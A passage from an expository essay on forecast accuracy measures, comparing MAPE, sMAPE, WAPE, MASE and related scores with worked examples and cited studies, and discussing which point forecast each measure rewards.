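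MAPE also fails when a scale's zero is arbitrary. If the forecast is 12°C and the day turns out to be 10°C, the error is 2 degrees, or 20%. For the same temperatures in Fahrenheit, the forecast is 53.6 and the actual value is 50, so the error is 7.2%. On the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero, it is 0.7%. Zero degrees Celsius is the freezing point of water, not an absence of temperature, so a percentage of a Celsius temperature has no meaning.

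Analysts also create this problem by rescaling their data. In *Quantum-classical hybrid models based on error correction for time series forecasting*, de Carvalho, Duarte and colleagues (2026) rescaled seven series to run from 0 to 1 and then computed MAPE. One series was the monthly air temperature in Nottingham. Its new zero is the lowest temperature in the data, so each percentage error is a percentage of how far the actual temperature was above that minimum. Hewamalage and colleagues report that they regularly see MAPE in published work on series with values between −1 and 1, where it is clearly unsuitable.

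### Low values in published rankings

In the hemorrhagic fever study, a small average error came with a high MAPE. The best model for Baoji missed by an average of 2.2 cases a month and had a MAPE of 40%, while the same type of model missed by 12.8 cases a month in Xi'an and had a MAPE of 34%. Low counts probably also changed the ranking of models in a third city, Xianyang. A neural network had the lowest MAPE there, at 35.9% against 45.8% for the classical SARIMA model, but its RMSE was 10.0 cases against SARIMA's 5.6, and its MAE was also higher.

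The counts were lower still in *Epidemiological insights into canine rabies in Chennai* (Naveenkumar, Bharathi and colleagues, 2025), a study of rabies in dogs in the Indian city. Over 108 months, confirmed cases averaged just under four a month and ranged from 0 to 13. The researchers held out the last twelve months and compared four models.

| Model | MAE | RMSE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prophet | 1.55 | 1.88 | 45.4% |
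| Bayesian structural time series | 1.61 | 1.97 | 77.7% |
| Generalized additive model | 1.64 | 1.96 | 68.1% |
| Seasonal decomposition with ARIMA | 2.07 | 2.42 | 67.6% |

Prophet, an automatic forecasting tool from Facebook, comes first on every measure, so the study's choice of model doesn't depend on MAPE, but the order of the other models does. The decomposition model is clearly last on MAE and RMSE but second on MAPE. The Bayesian model is within 0.06 cases of Prophet on MAE, but its MAPE is 32 percentage points higher.

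Small counts are the likely reason. In a month with one case, a forecast of three is off by two cases, or 200%. In a month with six cases, the same forecast is off by three cases, but only 50%. A model that makes its larger misses in the busier months can therefore have the largest errors in cases and still have a fairly low MAPE. If any of the twelve months had no cases, the MAPE scores also depend on how the software handled those months.

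The clearest reversal is in the quantum forecasting study, on yearly sunspot numbers, which fall close to zero about every eleven years. A model that combined a quantum and a classical component had a mean squared error of 0.0109, about two and a half times the 0.0044 of a model with two classical components. The second model also followed the series better overall, but the first had the lower MAPE, 59% against 62%. De Carvalho and colleagues attribute this to the first model's better forecasts at the lowest points.

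### Testing the repairs

The best-known repair is the symmetric MAPE, or sMAPE, which divides each miss by the average of the actual value and the forecast:

$$\text{sMAPE} = \frac{100}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{2\,|y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{|y_t| + |\hat{y}_t|}$$

Armstrong proposed something close to symmetric MAPE in 1985. Makridakis gave it that name in 1993 and used it in the M3 competition, which reported its results in 2000. The formula above is a later version. The M3 version had no absolute value signs in the denominator, and some of the M3 forecasts were negative. For an actual value of 10 and a forecast of −12, the M3 version gives an error of −2,200%, while the later version gives 200%. Hyndman could not reproduce the published M3 results with any of the definitions.

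For positive data all the versions agree, and no single error can exceed 200%. This prevents infinite scores, but sMAPE isn't symmetric. It penalizes low forecasts more than high ones that miss by the same amount. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 150 has an error of 40% and a forecast of 50 has an error of 67%.

sMAPE also fails to separate good forecasts from bad ones when the actual value is zero. *Long-Term Spatio-Temporal Forecasting of Monthly Rainfall in West Bengal* (2025) prefers sMAPE to MAPE because some districts have months with little or no rain, and describes it as well-behaved in dry months. It is bounded there, but in a month with no rain, forecasts of 1 mm and 100 mm both score 200%. If the forecast is also zero, the formula gives 0/0, which the rainfall study counts as no error. *Generalisation Bounds of Zero-Shot Economic Forecasting using Time Series Foundation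 Models* (2025) points out that the score becomes unstable when both values are close to zero.

For Baoji, Fan and colleagues averaged the results over three test years. The neural network with environmental data was the best of four models on RMSE, MAE, MAPE and MASE. It was the worst on sMAPE, but all four sMAPE scores lay between 53.6% and 54.4%. Because sMAPE hardly separated the models, it is a weak fix for MAPE.

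The median absolute percentage error, MdAPE, takes the middle percentage error instead of the average. With twelve months, it is the average of the sixth and seventh smallest errors. It stays finite with up to five months that have an actual value of zero, because their infinite errors rank last. *Reconstructing Missing Mandi Prices in North-East India with Regional Factors* (2026), a study of prices at wholesale produce markets, reports MdAPE alongside MAPE because small denominators affect percentages even when every price is positive.

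But a median discards a lot of information in a short test. A model that is 1% off in seven months and 100% off in the other five has an MdAPE of 1%. That model could be disastrous for a shop that makes most of its money in November and December, if those are among the five months it gets wrong.

WAPE, the weighted absolute percentage error (some authors call it WMAPE), adds up the misses and the actual values separately and divides once:

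$$\text{WAPE} = 100 \cdot \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t - \hat{y}_t|}{\sum_{t=1}^{n} |y_t|}$$

A's misses add up to 65 and the actual values to 1,102, which gives 5.9%. B's misses add up to 111, which gives 10.1%. The low month is now a small part of the total. *A systematic comparison of physics-informed neural networks and mechanistic models* (2026), a study of epidemic forecasts, uses WAPE for this reason. WAPE is undefined only if every actual value in the test is zero.

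The next table applies all four measures to the warehouse example, first with an actual value of 2 in the low month and then with 0. The forecasts are the same in both cases. Every forecast for an ordinary month is too high, which matters for sMAPE because it depends on the direction of a miss.

| Measure | A, low month 2 | B, low month 2 | A, low month 0 | B, low month 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAPE | 46.25% | 13.3% | undefined | undefined |
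| sMAPE | 16.4% | 12.1% | 21.1% | 25.4% |
| MdAPE | 5% | 10% | 5% | 10% |
| WAPE | 5.9% | 10.1% | 6.1% | 10.3% |

When the low month's actual value is 2, sMAPE still ranks B first, so it doesn't correct the ranking. When the actual value is 0, sMAPE ranks A first, because both models get the maximum error of 200% for that month and only the ordinary months determine the ranking. MdAPE and WAPE rank A first in both cases.

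WAPE is the best of these repairs for a single series. Dividing the top and bottom of its formula by the number of months shows that it equals the MAE divided by the average actual value. Two models that forecast the same months share that average, so WAPE always ranks them as MAE does. In the rabies study, it would put the decomposition model last. Unlike MAE, WAPE has no units, so a manager can read a value of 6% as "off by 6% of what we sold".

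WAPE still needs a true zero. The 12°C forecast for a 10°C day has a WAPE of 20% in Celsius and 7.2% in Fahrenheit, just like its MAPE. Pooling several series also brings back the problem that made people leave RMSE, because small series hardly count. If a model is 5% off on a product that sells 1,000 a month and 50% off on one that sells 10, the pooled WAPE is 5.4%, while the average of the two separate WAPEs is 27.5%. Kazemzadeh and Naderi warn that these are different statistics, and a reader who sees only "WAPE" in a report has to guess which one was used.

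WAPE has another weakness, which matters most when the test is short. Its divisor comes from the test months, so WAPE changes with the level of that particular year. A model that misses by 5 cases a month has a WAPE of 5% in a year that averages 100 cases a month and 10% in a year that averages 50, even if the second year was no harder to forecast. In *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, Hyndman and Koehler take the divisor from the training months instead. They test the measures used in the M-competition and the M3 competition on three awkward real series and recommend none of them.

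## The case for scaled errors

Hyndman and Koehler divide every error by the naive forecast's mean absolute error over the training months. Their measure is the mean absolute scaled error, or MASE. For a series with $T$ training months, it is

$$\text{MASE} = \frac{\text{test MAE}}{\big(|y_2 - y_1| + |y_3 - y_2| + \dots + |y_T - y_{T-1}|\big)/(T-1)}$$

The divisor is the mean absolute change from one month to the next in the training data. The naive forecast has no parameters to fit, so its training errors are genuine one-month-ahead forecast errors, unlike those of a fitted model.

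Suppose the warehouse's shipments changed by an average of 8 pallets from month to month during training. Model A's MAE of 5.42 then gives a MASE of 0.68, and Model B's 9.25 gives 1.16. If shipments in the low month fall from 2 pallets to 0, MAPE is undefined, but the two MASE scores only rise to 0.70 and 1.18. Counting boxes instead of pallets leaves the scores unchanged, since it multiplies both the errors and the divisor by 50. MASE also works for temperatures, because it uses only differences between values and so doesn't depend on where the scale puts zero.

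On a single series, MASE divides every model's MAE by the same number, so it ranks models exactly as MAE does. It can't make a twelve-month ranking more reliable, but it does show whether an error is large for that series. *A new accuracy measure based on bounded relative error* (Chen, Twycross and Garibaldi, 2017) gives two examples from stock forecasting. One group reported an average error of 84 and claimed to beat earlier models, although the index moved by 83 on average. Another reported a seemingly excellent MAPE of 1.3%, but the price moved by about 1.2% a day.

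The squared counterpart is the root mean squared scaled error, RMSSE:

$$\text{RMSSE} = \frac{\text{test RMSE}}{\sqrt{\big((y_2 - y_1)^2 + (y_3 - y_2)^2 + \dots + (y_T - y_{T-1})^2\big)/(T-1)}}$$

The M5 competition used the root mean squared scaled error to score 28-day forecasts of 42,840 series of daily Walmart sales. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020) explain in *The M5 Accuracy competition* that many of the series are mostly zeros, so absolute errors would have favored forecasts close to zero. The organizers calculated each divisor from the product's first sale onward, because many products went on sale partway through the data. They weighted the series by recent sales in dollars, whereas the M4 organizers counted every series equally.

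If the warehouse's monthly changes follow a normal distribution and average 8 pallets in size, their root mean square is about 10. A's RMSSE is then 0.56 and B's is 0.96. The same forecasts from B therefore score worse than 1 by MASE but better than 1 by RMSSE.

### Disney, lubricants and series N0472

Hyndman and Koehler used three real series to argue for MASE: N0472 from the M3 competition, monthly returns on Walt Disney stock, and monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. They forecast each one with four simple methods: the average of all past values, the naive forecast, simple exponential smoothing (a weighted average that favors recent months) and Holt's method, which adds a trend. They then calculated the measures that earlier researchers had recommended for comparing accuracy across many series.

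Most of those measures were infinite or undefined for at least one series. The Disney returns and the lubricant sales contain exact zeros, which make percentage errors unusable, and some of the sMAPE values were negative. Some consecutive values in N0472 are identical, so the naive forecast has an error of zero there, and any measure that divides by the naive error for the same observation divides by zero. Only MASE could be used for all three series. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* stresses that such data are not unusual, since zeros are common in sales of slow-moving products and repeated values occur in all sorts of series.

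This is good evidence against the older measures but weaker evidence for MASE. MAE would also have given a finite number for every series, and the comparison left it out only because nobody recommends averaging it over series in different units. Also, a measure that always gives a finite number doesn't necessarily pick the better method.

### Dividing by the naive error in the same month

Armstrong and Collopy recommended relative errors, which divide the model's error in each month by the naive forecast's error in that month. This way, a month that was hard to forecast by any method no longer counts heavily against the model. But the naive forecast's error is the change from one month to the next, which can be close to zero even in a series whose values never are, such as electricity demand. Dividing by it can make the relative error very large, even though MAPE is safe to use on the same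 series.

As with percentage errors, the expected ratio is infinite if the naive error can fall arbitrarily close to zero while the model's error doesn't shrink too. When both errors are independent normal variables with mean zero, their ratio follows a Cauchy distribution, whose tails are so fat that it has no mean, so averaging over more months doesn't make the result more stable. In the warehouse example, the naive path is exactly right in eleven of the twelve months, so the relative errors for those months are infinite.

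A geometric mean of the ratios is less sensitive to huge values, but it has to leave out any month in which either error is exactly zero. It can also be misleading, because it can favor one method over another with the same error variance. *Measuring forecasting accuracy* (Davydenko and Fildes, 2013) compares a method with normal errors to one with fat-tailed errors and the same variance. The geometric mean relative error is 0.69 in favor of the fat-tailed method, which makes more tiny errors and more enormous ones.

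Chen and colleagues prefer to divide the model's miss by the sum of the model's miss and the benchmark's, so that no month can score above 1. In the warehouse example, every month in which the naive path is exactly right scores 1 for both models, whether the miss was 5 pallets or 10. Only the low month separates the models, and B does slightly better, averaging 0.918 against 0.924.

### Why 1 is not always the line to beat

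A's MASE of 0.68 means that its absolute errors in the test were, on average, 68% as large as the naive forecast's one-month-ahead absolute errors in training. The two sets of errors come from different months and possibly different horizons, so this doesn't mean that A beat the naive forecast in the test.

MASE depends heavily on the forecast horizon. If a series is a random walk with normal steps, the average size of the naive forecast's error grows with the square root of the horizon. Its expected MASE over a twelve-month path from one origin is therefore the average of $\sqrt{1}, \sqrt{2}, \dots, \sqrt{12}$, or 2.44. The naive forecast is the best possible one for such a series, so no model can be expected to score below 2.44, let alone below 1. *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy* explains in its M3 results that a MASE of 2 at some horizon means errors about twice as large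 as the naive forecast's one-step errors in training. *PULSE* (2026), a paper on a neural forecasting method, also warns that the one-step naive forecast is a relatively strong reference for models that predict many steps at once.

Hewamalage and colleagues point out that this makes MASE values from tests with different horizons incomparable. The remedy is to use naive forecasts over the same horizons in the divisor, which is more work and harder to explain. With monthly data there is a simpler option, which is to put the seasonal naive forecast in the divisor:

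$$\frac{1}{T-12}\sum_{t=13}^{T}|y_t - y_{t-12}|$$

This removes the mismatch for paths of up to twelve months, because the seasonal naive forecast uses the value from exactly twelve months earlier for every month. *fev-bench* (2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, uses this divisor for monthly series.

Even then, the test year can be harder or easier to forecast than the training years. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) explains that the seasonal naive forecast's own MASE on held-out months compares its errors there with its past errors, so it needn't be 1, and often isn't. In *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026), the seasonal naive forecast scores 1.859 on the monthly series of the first M-competition, 1.243 on those of M3 and 1.301 on those of M4. A model can therefore score above 1 and still beat the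 seasonal naive forecast, as a neural network does on the first set with 1.251, which is a third lower.

The obvious fix is to print the naive forecast's MASE in the row below the model's. The M5 organizers scored the naive forecast the same way as the entrants, and only 2,666 of the 5,507 teams beat it.

### A divisor that can be small or out of date

MASE is undefined if the series never changed during training. Hyndman and Koehler's defenders regard that case as irrelevant because nobody needs a model for a constant series, but a series can be nearly constant. Suppose the warehouse shipped 100 pallets in each of 108 training months except one, when it shipped 101. Two of the 107 month-to-month changes are one pallet and the rest are zero, so the divisor is 2/107, or about 0.019. A's MASE is 290 and B's is 495. Their order is still right, but the numbers are useless. In an average over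 100 series, this one would add 2.9 to A's score.

Benchmarks now tend to check whether the seasonal divisor in a scaled error is close to zero. *fev-bench* notes that slow-selling products can cause this, and reports that none of its tasks is affected. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) treats MASE as undefined when the divisor is zero or unavailable, and records such cases separately instead of substituting a number.

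A short training period makes the divisor noisy and possibly small. If the changes are independent and normal, the estimate of their average size has a standard deviation of about 7% with 107 changes and about 16% with 23.

Old data are a more common problem. Chen and colleagues point out that MASE assumes month-to-month changes keep roughly the same size over time. Say the warehouse's shipments typically changed by 4 pallets a month in the first half of training and by 12 in the second half, after the business grew. The divisor is the average, 8, so a model that misses by 10 gets a MASE of 1.25, although the naive forecast would now miss by 12. A forecaster can calculate the divisor from just the last few training years, but this leaves fewer changes to average.

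### Averages over many series

Davydenko and Fildes object to averaging MASE over series because series with small divisors, which tend to be short, produce outliers, and because the average is biased in favor of the benchmark. If a model halves the naive forecast's error on one series and doubles it on another, the ratios are 0.5 and 2. Their average is 1.25, so the model looks 25% worse than naive. Davydenko and Fildes (2016), in *Forecast Error Measures*, add that a ranking by arithmetic mean can depend on which method serves as the benchmark. If the model were the benchmark here, the naive forecast would also score 1.25. They recommend the geometric mean of the ratios, which is 1 either way.

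The data were monthly forecasts for 412 products from a European supplier of household and personal care goods, where experts adjusted forecasts produced by software. When the experts raised a forecast, MASE was 0.97 both before and after, which suggests that these adjustments did not improve accuracy. The geometric mean of the MAE ratios, however, showed a 4% improvement. For all adjustments together, MASE fell from 0.96 to 0.90, or about 6%, while the geometric mean showed a 10% improvement.

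The outlier objection seems arithmetically right to me, but the bias objection depends on what the errors cost. Suppose the naive forecast misses by 8 pallets on each of the two series, and the model misses by 4 on one and 16 on the other. The model misses by 20 pallets in total and the naive forecast by 16, so for a firm that pays by the pallet, the arithmetic mean of the ratios is correct in rating the model 25% worse. The geometric mean, which shows no difference, suits someone who thinks that halving one error makes up for doubling another. It can also be distorted by very small errors. Hewamalage and colleagues note that a model with a perfect score on one series gets a perfect geometric mean, however badly it does on the rest. None of this affects a forecaster with only one series, who has no ratios to average.

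### Explaining it to a manager, and testing it

Hewamalage and colleagues also report the complaint that MASE is hard to use in business because it compares a forecast with errors from a different period, and that its main users are researchers. A WAPE of 6% is easier to understand than a MASE of 0.68, but a manager still has to ask whether 6% is good. Reporting the MASE as "our misses are about two thirds of the usual month-to-month change" takes more words but answers that question.

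Another argument for MASE is that absolute scaled errors suit the Diebold–Mariano test, the standard check of whether two forecasts are equally accurate. The test uses the loss differential, which is one model's loss minus the other's in the same month, and its theory requires that difference to have a finite mean and variance. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, argues that squared, absolute and absolute scaled errors meet this condition, while percentage, symmetric percentage and relative errors do not. Franses simulated 1,000 one-step forecasts from each of two models, 10,000 times over. The test statistic followed the normal distribution predicted by the theory for the first three kinds of error, but was far from it for the others.

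This is a strong argument for MASE over MAPE, but it doesn't support choosing MASE over MAE. Dividing every loss by the same number changes the average difference and its standard error in the same proportion, so the test result is identical. A simulation with 1,000 forecasts also can't show how the test behaves with twelve.

### Dividing by the naive error in the test months

Many recent studies divide the model's error by the naive forecast's average error over the test months. *A Unified Scaling Law for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) divides a model's MASE by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE at the same origins and horizons. On a single series, the training error in both denominators cancels, leaving the relative MAE, which is the model's test MAE divided by the naive forecast's. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) does much the same and then takes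 a geometric mean across datasets. A skill score is 1 minus such a ratio, so a positive score means the model beat the benchmark. On US unemployment, the random forest's RMSE is 1% lower than the naive forecast's, which gives a skill score of about 2% in squared error.

A ratio below 1 means that the model beat the naive forecast in this test, at these horizons, even if the series has grown since the training period. People wrongly read a MASE below 1 the same way. The drawback of these ratios is that the divisor is calculated from only as many months as the test contains. The table shows the warehouse models' scores with three divisors, first for the test year with the closure in the middle and then for a year in which the warehouse ships 100 pallets every month and the models miss by their usual 5 and 10.

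| Divisor | A, closure | B, closure | A, no closure | B, no closure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive MAE, training months | 0.68 | 1.16 | 0.63 | 1.25 |
| Naive MAE, test months, all forecast in December | 0.66 | 1.13 | infinite | infinite |
| Naive MAE, test months, one month ahead | 0.33 | 0.57 | infinite | infinite |

B's forecasts are the same in the second and third rows, but B goes from worse than naive to far better than naive because the one-month-ahead naive forecast misses the closure and then the recovery. Without the closure, the naive forecast is perfect, so the ratio is infinite. Twelve identical months are artificial, but any unusually calm year shrinks the divisor in the same way.

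For a less extreme case, suppose a naive forecast has independent normal errors and a long-run MAE of 8. Over twelve test months, its MAE will usually fall between about 4.6 and 11.4. A model with an MAE of 7 could then have a relative MAE from 0.61 to 1.5. If the divisor instead comes from 108 training months, the range is only about 0.77 to 1.02.

That calculation holds the model's own error fixed, which can make the ratio look noisier than it is. A month that is bad for the model is often bad for the naive forecast too, and then part of the noise cancels. If the two errors are equally variable, the ratio is steadier than the model's MAE only when the sizes of the two errors have a correlation above roughly one half. A large error shared by both forecasts can also hide the model's improvement in other months. In the unemployment test, April 2020 dominates both the numerator and denominator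 of the ratio. A model that halved the naive forecast's error in the other 184 months, but missed April 2020 by the same 10.4 points, would have a skill of only 10% in squared error.

A single twelve-month path also has only one error at each horizon, which Hyndman and Koehler give as a reason for scaling by the training months. The ratio at h = 7, for example, is just one month's relative error, with the same problems when its divisor is near zero. MASE can still score that forecast because its divisor is an average over the whole training period.

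## Which number a point forecast should aim at

On a single series, MASE and WAPE rank models in the same order as MAE, and RMSSE ranks them in the same order as RMSE, so the main choice is between squared, absolute and percentage error. Some statisticians argue that none of the three is inherently best. A point forecast summarizes a range of possible outcomes in one number, and each measure favors a different summary. They therefore recommend that forecasters choose the summary first and then a measure that suits it.

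Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, simulated 100,000 daily values of a volatile asset to show that the ranking of forecasters can depend on the error measure. An imaginary statistician knows the process that generates the values and forecasts the true expected value each day, while a pessimist forecasts 0.05 every day. The statistician has the lower mean squared error, 5.07 against 7.61, but the pessimist has the lower mean absolute error, 0.96 against 0.97, and by far the lower percentage error. Chance can't explain this over 100,000 forecasts. The statistician forecasts the mean, but the median minimizes expected absolute error, and in this simulation the median is less than half the mean. When the statistician forecasts the median instead, the absolute error falls to 0.86.

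### Three best forecasts for the same month

Let $Y$ be next month's unknown value and $x$ the forecast. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

$$E\left[(Y-x)^2\right] = \text{Var}(Y) + \left(E[Y]-x\right)^2$$

The forecast affects only the second part, which is zero when $x$ is the mean.

For absolute error, imagine raising the forecast by a tiny step. The miss grows by that step if the outcome is below the forecast and shrinks by the same step if it is above. The expected error therefore changes at the rate

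$$\frac{d}{dx}\,E|Y-x| = P(Y<x) - P(Y>x)$$

This is zero when the outcome is equally likely to fall on either side, so the best forecast is the median.

Percentage error is absolute error with a weight of $1/y$ on each outcome. If $Y$ is positive and has density $f$,

$$E\left[\frac{|Y-x|}{Y}\right] = \int_0^\infty |y-x|\,\frac{f(y)}{y}\,dy$$

Dividing the outcome density $f(y)$ by $y$ and rescaling the result to integrate to 1 gives a new distribution with more weight on low outcomes. The best forecast under MAPE is the median of this new distribution. It can't be above the ordinary median, $m$, because outcomes below $m$ get a weight greater than $1/m$ and outcomes above $m$ get a smaller one, so at least half of the new distribution lies at or below $m$. Yanchenko, Deng and colleagues (2021), in *Hierarchical Dynamic Modeling for Individualized Bayesian Forecasting*, a study of supermarket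 purchases, note that the best MAPE forecast is sometimes much lower than $m$. If outcomes can come so close to zero that the rescaling is impossible, the best forecast under MAPE is as close to zero as the forecaster is willing to go.

Suppose next month's sales follow a lognormal distribution, meaning that their logarithm is normal, with a median of 100 and a log standard deviation of 0.5. About two thirds of such months fall between 61 and 165, and the upper tail is longer than the lower one. The mean is $100\,e^{0.5^2/2}$, or 113. Dividing the density by $y$ moves the bell curve of the logarithms down by $0.5^2$ without changing its width, so the reweighted median is $100\,e^{-0.25}$, or 78. Over an endless run of such months, the three forecasts would score as follows:

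| Forecast every month | RMSE | MAE | MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 (mean) | 60.4 | 44.7 | 50.5% |
| 100 (median) | 61.8 | 43.4 | 43.4% |
| 78 (reweighted median) | 70.0 | 47.5 | 38.3% |

Three forecasters who agree completely about how sales behave could submit these three numbers, and each would score best on a different measure, even though none knows more than the others.

The gap between the forecasts depends on how uncertain the month is. With a log standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 0.5, the best forecasts are 100.5, 100 and 99, and hardly anyone would care which one a model produced. A symmetric distribution brings the mean and median together, but MAPE can still fail to favor them over lower forecasts. De Myttenaere and colleagues give an example in which the outcome is 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The mean and the median are both 2, yet any forecast from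 1, the lowest possible outcome, to 2 has the same expected MAPE, 40%.

An error measure can shape forecasts even if it is used only to choose between methods. *Are you sure you're precise?* (R-bloggers, 2019) explains that choosing the method with the lowest MAE favors forecasts close to the median. Tofallis, in *A better measure of relative prediction accuracy for model selection*, shows that MAPE systematically selects methods whose predictions are too low. Differences in training can also skew a comparison. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that compare models by MAE after training only the new model on absolute error and all its competitors on squared error. Part of the new model's lead may then come from being trained to predict the median while the others are trained to predict the mean.

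### What the forecast is for

A firm that adds up its monthly forecasts into a yearly budget needs forecasts of the mean, because the mean of a sum is always the sum of the means. In the lognormal example, twelve forecasts of 113 add up to about 1,360, the average yearly total. A firm that chose its model by MAPE would forecast 78 each month, or about 935 for the year, which is almost a third too low.

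The choice of error measure also matters when forecasts for several products are added up. *Commentary on evaluating hierarchical forecasts* (2022) gives an example of two products whose sales follow the same skewed gamma distribution with a mean of 2. The best forecast for each product is 2 under squared error, 1.678 under MAE and 0.693 under MAPE. If the two products sell independently, the best MAPE forecast for their total is 2.674, nearly twice the sum of the separate forecasts, 1.386.

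Some decisions need a number other than the forecasts that score best on the three measures. A shop that wants to run out of stock in only one month in twenty needs the value that sales will stay below 95% of the time, which is 228 in the lognormal example. It can test forecasts of that value with the pinball loss, which adds 0.95 for each unit the forecast was too low and 0.05 for each unit it was too high.

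### When most months are zero

If a product sells nothing in more than half of all months, its median is zero, and so is the best forecast under MAE. Suppose a spare part sells ten units in 40% of months and none in the rest. Always forecasting zero gives an MAE of 4, while forecasting the mean, 4 units, gives 4.8. The mean has the lower RMSE, 4.9 against 6.3 for zero, but MASE ranks the two forecasts in the same order as MAE. A shop that chose its forecast by MAE would never stock the part, although customers buy 48 a year on average. Yanchenko and colleagues find that the best forecast can also be zero under a version of MAPE adjusted to handle zeros.

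A short test can produce this result even when the median is not zero. If the part sells in 60% of months, its median is ten units, but about 16% of twelve-month tests will have seven or more months with no sales. In those tests, a forecast of zero has a lower MAE than a forecast of ten.

### Is the disagreement chance?

RMSE and MAPE would still rank the forecasts of 113 and 78 differently after a thousand years of test months, so a disagreement between two measures doesn't prove that the test was too short. Agreement doesn't prove that it was long enough, either. The forecast of 113 has a lower RMSE than 78 exactly when the test months average more than 95.6, which is halfway between the two. If the months are independent, about 15% of twelve-month tests fall short of that average, and 78 then has the lower RMSE by chance. With 60 test months, this happens less than 1% of the time.

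When RMSE and MAPE rank two models differently, a quick way to look for the cause is to compare the levels of the forecasts. If the measures disagree because the models aim at different summaries, the model with the better MAPE should usually forecast lower. In the warehouse example, Model B has the better MAPE but forecasts higher in every ordinary month, 110 pallets against A's 105. It has the better MAPE only because of the month of the closure.

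A more thorough check is to take a separate point forecast from every model for each error measure. If a model produces a full distribution of possible outcomes, the forecaster can use its mean for RMSE, its median for MAE and its reweighted median for MAPE. *Probabilistic forecasting of heterogeneous consumer transaction-sales time series* (2018) applies this approach to supermarket sales, using each model's median for absolute error and its reweighted median for MAPE. If one model then scores best on every measure, the measures disagreed earlier because the models' point forecasts were aimed at different targets.

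If a model gives only single numbers, a rough substitute is to multiply all its forecasts by a constant, chosen separately for each measure. Each constant should be the one that scores best on forecasts made before the test began. Choosing it on the twelve test months would tune the model to the same data used to test it.

If the disagreement remains, it may be real or due to chance, and the forecaster can check whether it depends on one or two months. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) cites a result by Patton that even two measures with the same target can rank forecasters differently if a model is misspecified, contains estimation error, or uses information that the other model lacks. Nearly every real model meets at least one of these conditions. For example, one model may be better in busy months and another in quiet ones, so the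 ranking depends on which months the measure weights more heavily.

Some disagreement between error measures persists even in very large tests. *QuitoBench* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, ranks models by both MAE and mean squared error on 232,200 test cases. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean identical orders. The same neural network comes first in both and the same three methods come last, so the rankings differ among the models in between.

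### Should one forecast face several measures?

Many researchers report several measures for the same forecast, or average the rankings into a consensus. Their best argument, which Armstrong and Collopy make, is that people use forecasts for different decisions, so several measures may be relevant. Armstrong and Collopy add that a consensus might make up for the defects of each measure. The abstract of *Forecasting and loss functions* argues that forecasts have too many uses for it to be practical to train a model on the measure that scores it, and that there is little evidence that doing so would change the results of comparisons. *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, a large empirical study, found only small differences between the average rankings that different measures produce.

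Armstrong and Collopy also have evidence that much of the disagreement between error measures is noise. They ranked eleven forecasting methods by six measures, and the average correlation between the rankings was 0.34 with 18 annual series and 0.68 with 90. The correlation between RMSE and the median relative error, for example, rose from −0.31 to 0.79. They concluded that the measures were assessing the same thing. But the correlation between RMSE and MAPE rose only from 0.44 to 0.51. That could be because the two measures have different targets, or because the series with the largest numbers dominate RMSE.

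Their consensus ranking was less impressive. They took small samples of about 20 series and checked how well each sample's ranking of the methods matched the ranking from all the series. On quarterly data the consensus had a correlation of 0.56 with the full ranking, against 0.41 for the geometric mean relative error alone. On annual data the consensus did slightly worse, with 0.81 against 0.85.

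Kolassa (2020), in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, a commentary on the M4 competition, opposes scoring one point forecast with several measures. If each measure has its own best forecast, a forecaster should usually submit a different number for each. Kolassa also wrote the part on accuracy measures in *Forecasting* (2020), a long survey of the field, and argued there that the practice usually makes no sense. Yet *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) cites Kolassa's commentary as its reason for reporting four measures, on the grounds that papers reporting only one usually don't defend their choice.

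Gneiting's position is between the two. Several measures are fine if they all have the same target, and a forecasting competition that uses measures with different targets should let participants submit a separate forecast for each. The US Census Bureau planned to judge its population estimates against the 2010 census by five measures, including RMSE and MAPE, and Gneiting called minimizing both an impossible task. A forecaster who wants the mean but also wants a measure without units can use QLIKE, which is

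$$\frac{y}{x} - \ln\frac{y}{x} - 1$$

for each month. Its expected value is smallest when the forecast is the mean, and it depends only on the ratio of the actual value to the forecast. Like MAPE, though, it can't handle an actual value of zero.

In the lognormal example, the winner of a consensus ranking depends on which measures the analyst includes. The forecasts of 113, 100 and 78 tie on RMSE and MAPE together, because each has ranks that add up to 4. Adding MAE puts 100 first, adding RMSSE instead puts 113 first, and adding the mean squared percentage error instead puts 78 first. The analyst can therefore decide the winner without having to say what the forecast is for.

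Averaging ranks also ignores the size of the differences. *Model selection with proper scoring rules on data sets of time series* (2026) compares forecasts from the true distribution with forecasts from one that is too narrow. With only four test steps per series, the narrow distribution gets the better average rank, although the true one gets the better average score.

Reporting a second measure as a warning is easier to defend. Islam and Mohammed (2026), in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard*, treat agreement between measures as evidence and disagreement as a reason for caution. They forecast monthly spending by 1,887 business customers. LightGBM, a machine-learning method, had a better average RMSSE than the company's existing method, 0.908 against 1.090, but a significantly worse absolute error when they pooled the errors of all customers. The switch from squared to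 absolute error can't be the whole cause, since LightGBM had the better MASE too. Pooling probably gave big customers more weight, while the averages of the scaled errors counted every customer equally. The second measure was useful because it raised the question of how to weight customers, which a consensus ranking would have hidden.

How much the choice of target matters depends mostly on the series. A country's total electricity demand varies little around its forecast, so the mean, the median and the reweighted median nearly coincide, and a model that wins on one measure will usually do well on the others. For a slow-selling product or a disease with occasional outbreaks, the three can differ by a third or more, and if the forecaster hasn't chosen one before the test, the error measure determines the target by default.

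## How many test months it takes to tell two models apart

A forecaster who has settled on an error measure still has to ask whether the model with the lower score was better or just luckier. The two scores can't answer that. The answer depends on how much the gap between the models varies from month to month, so statisticians compare the models one month at a time. The loss differential for month $t$ is

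$$d_t = L(e_{A,t}) - L(e_{B,t})$$

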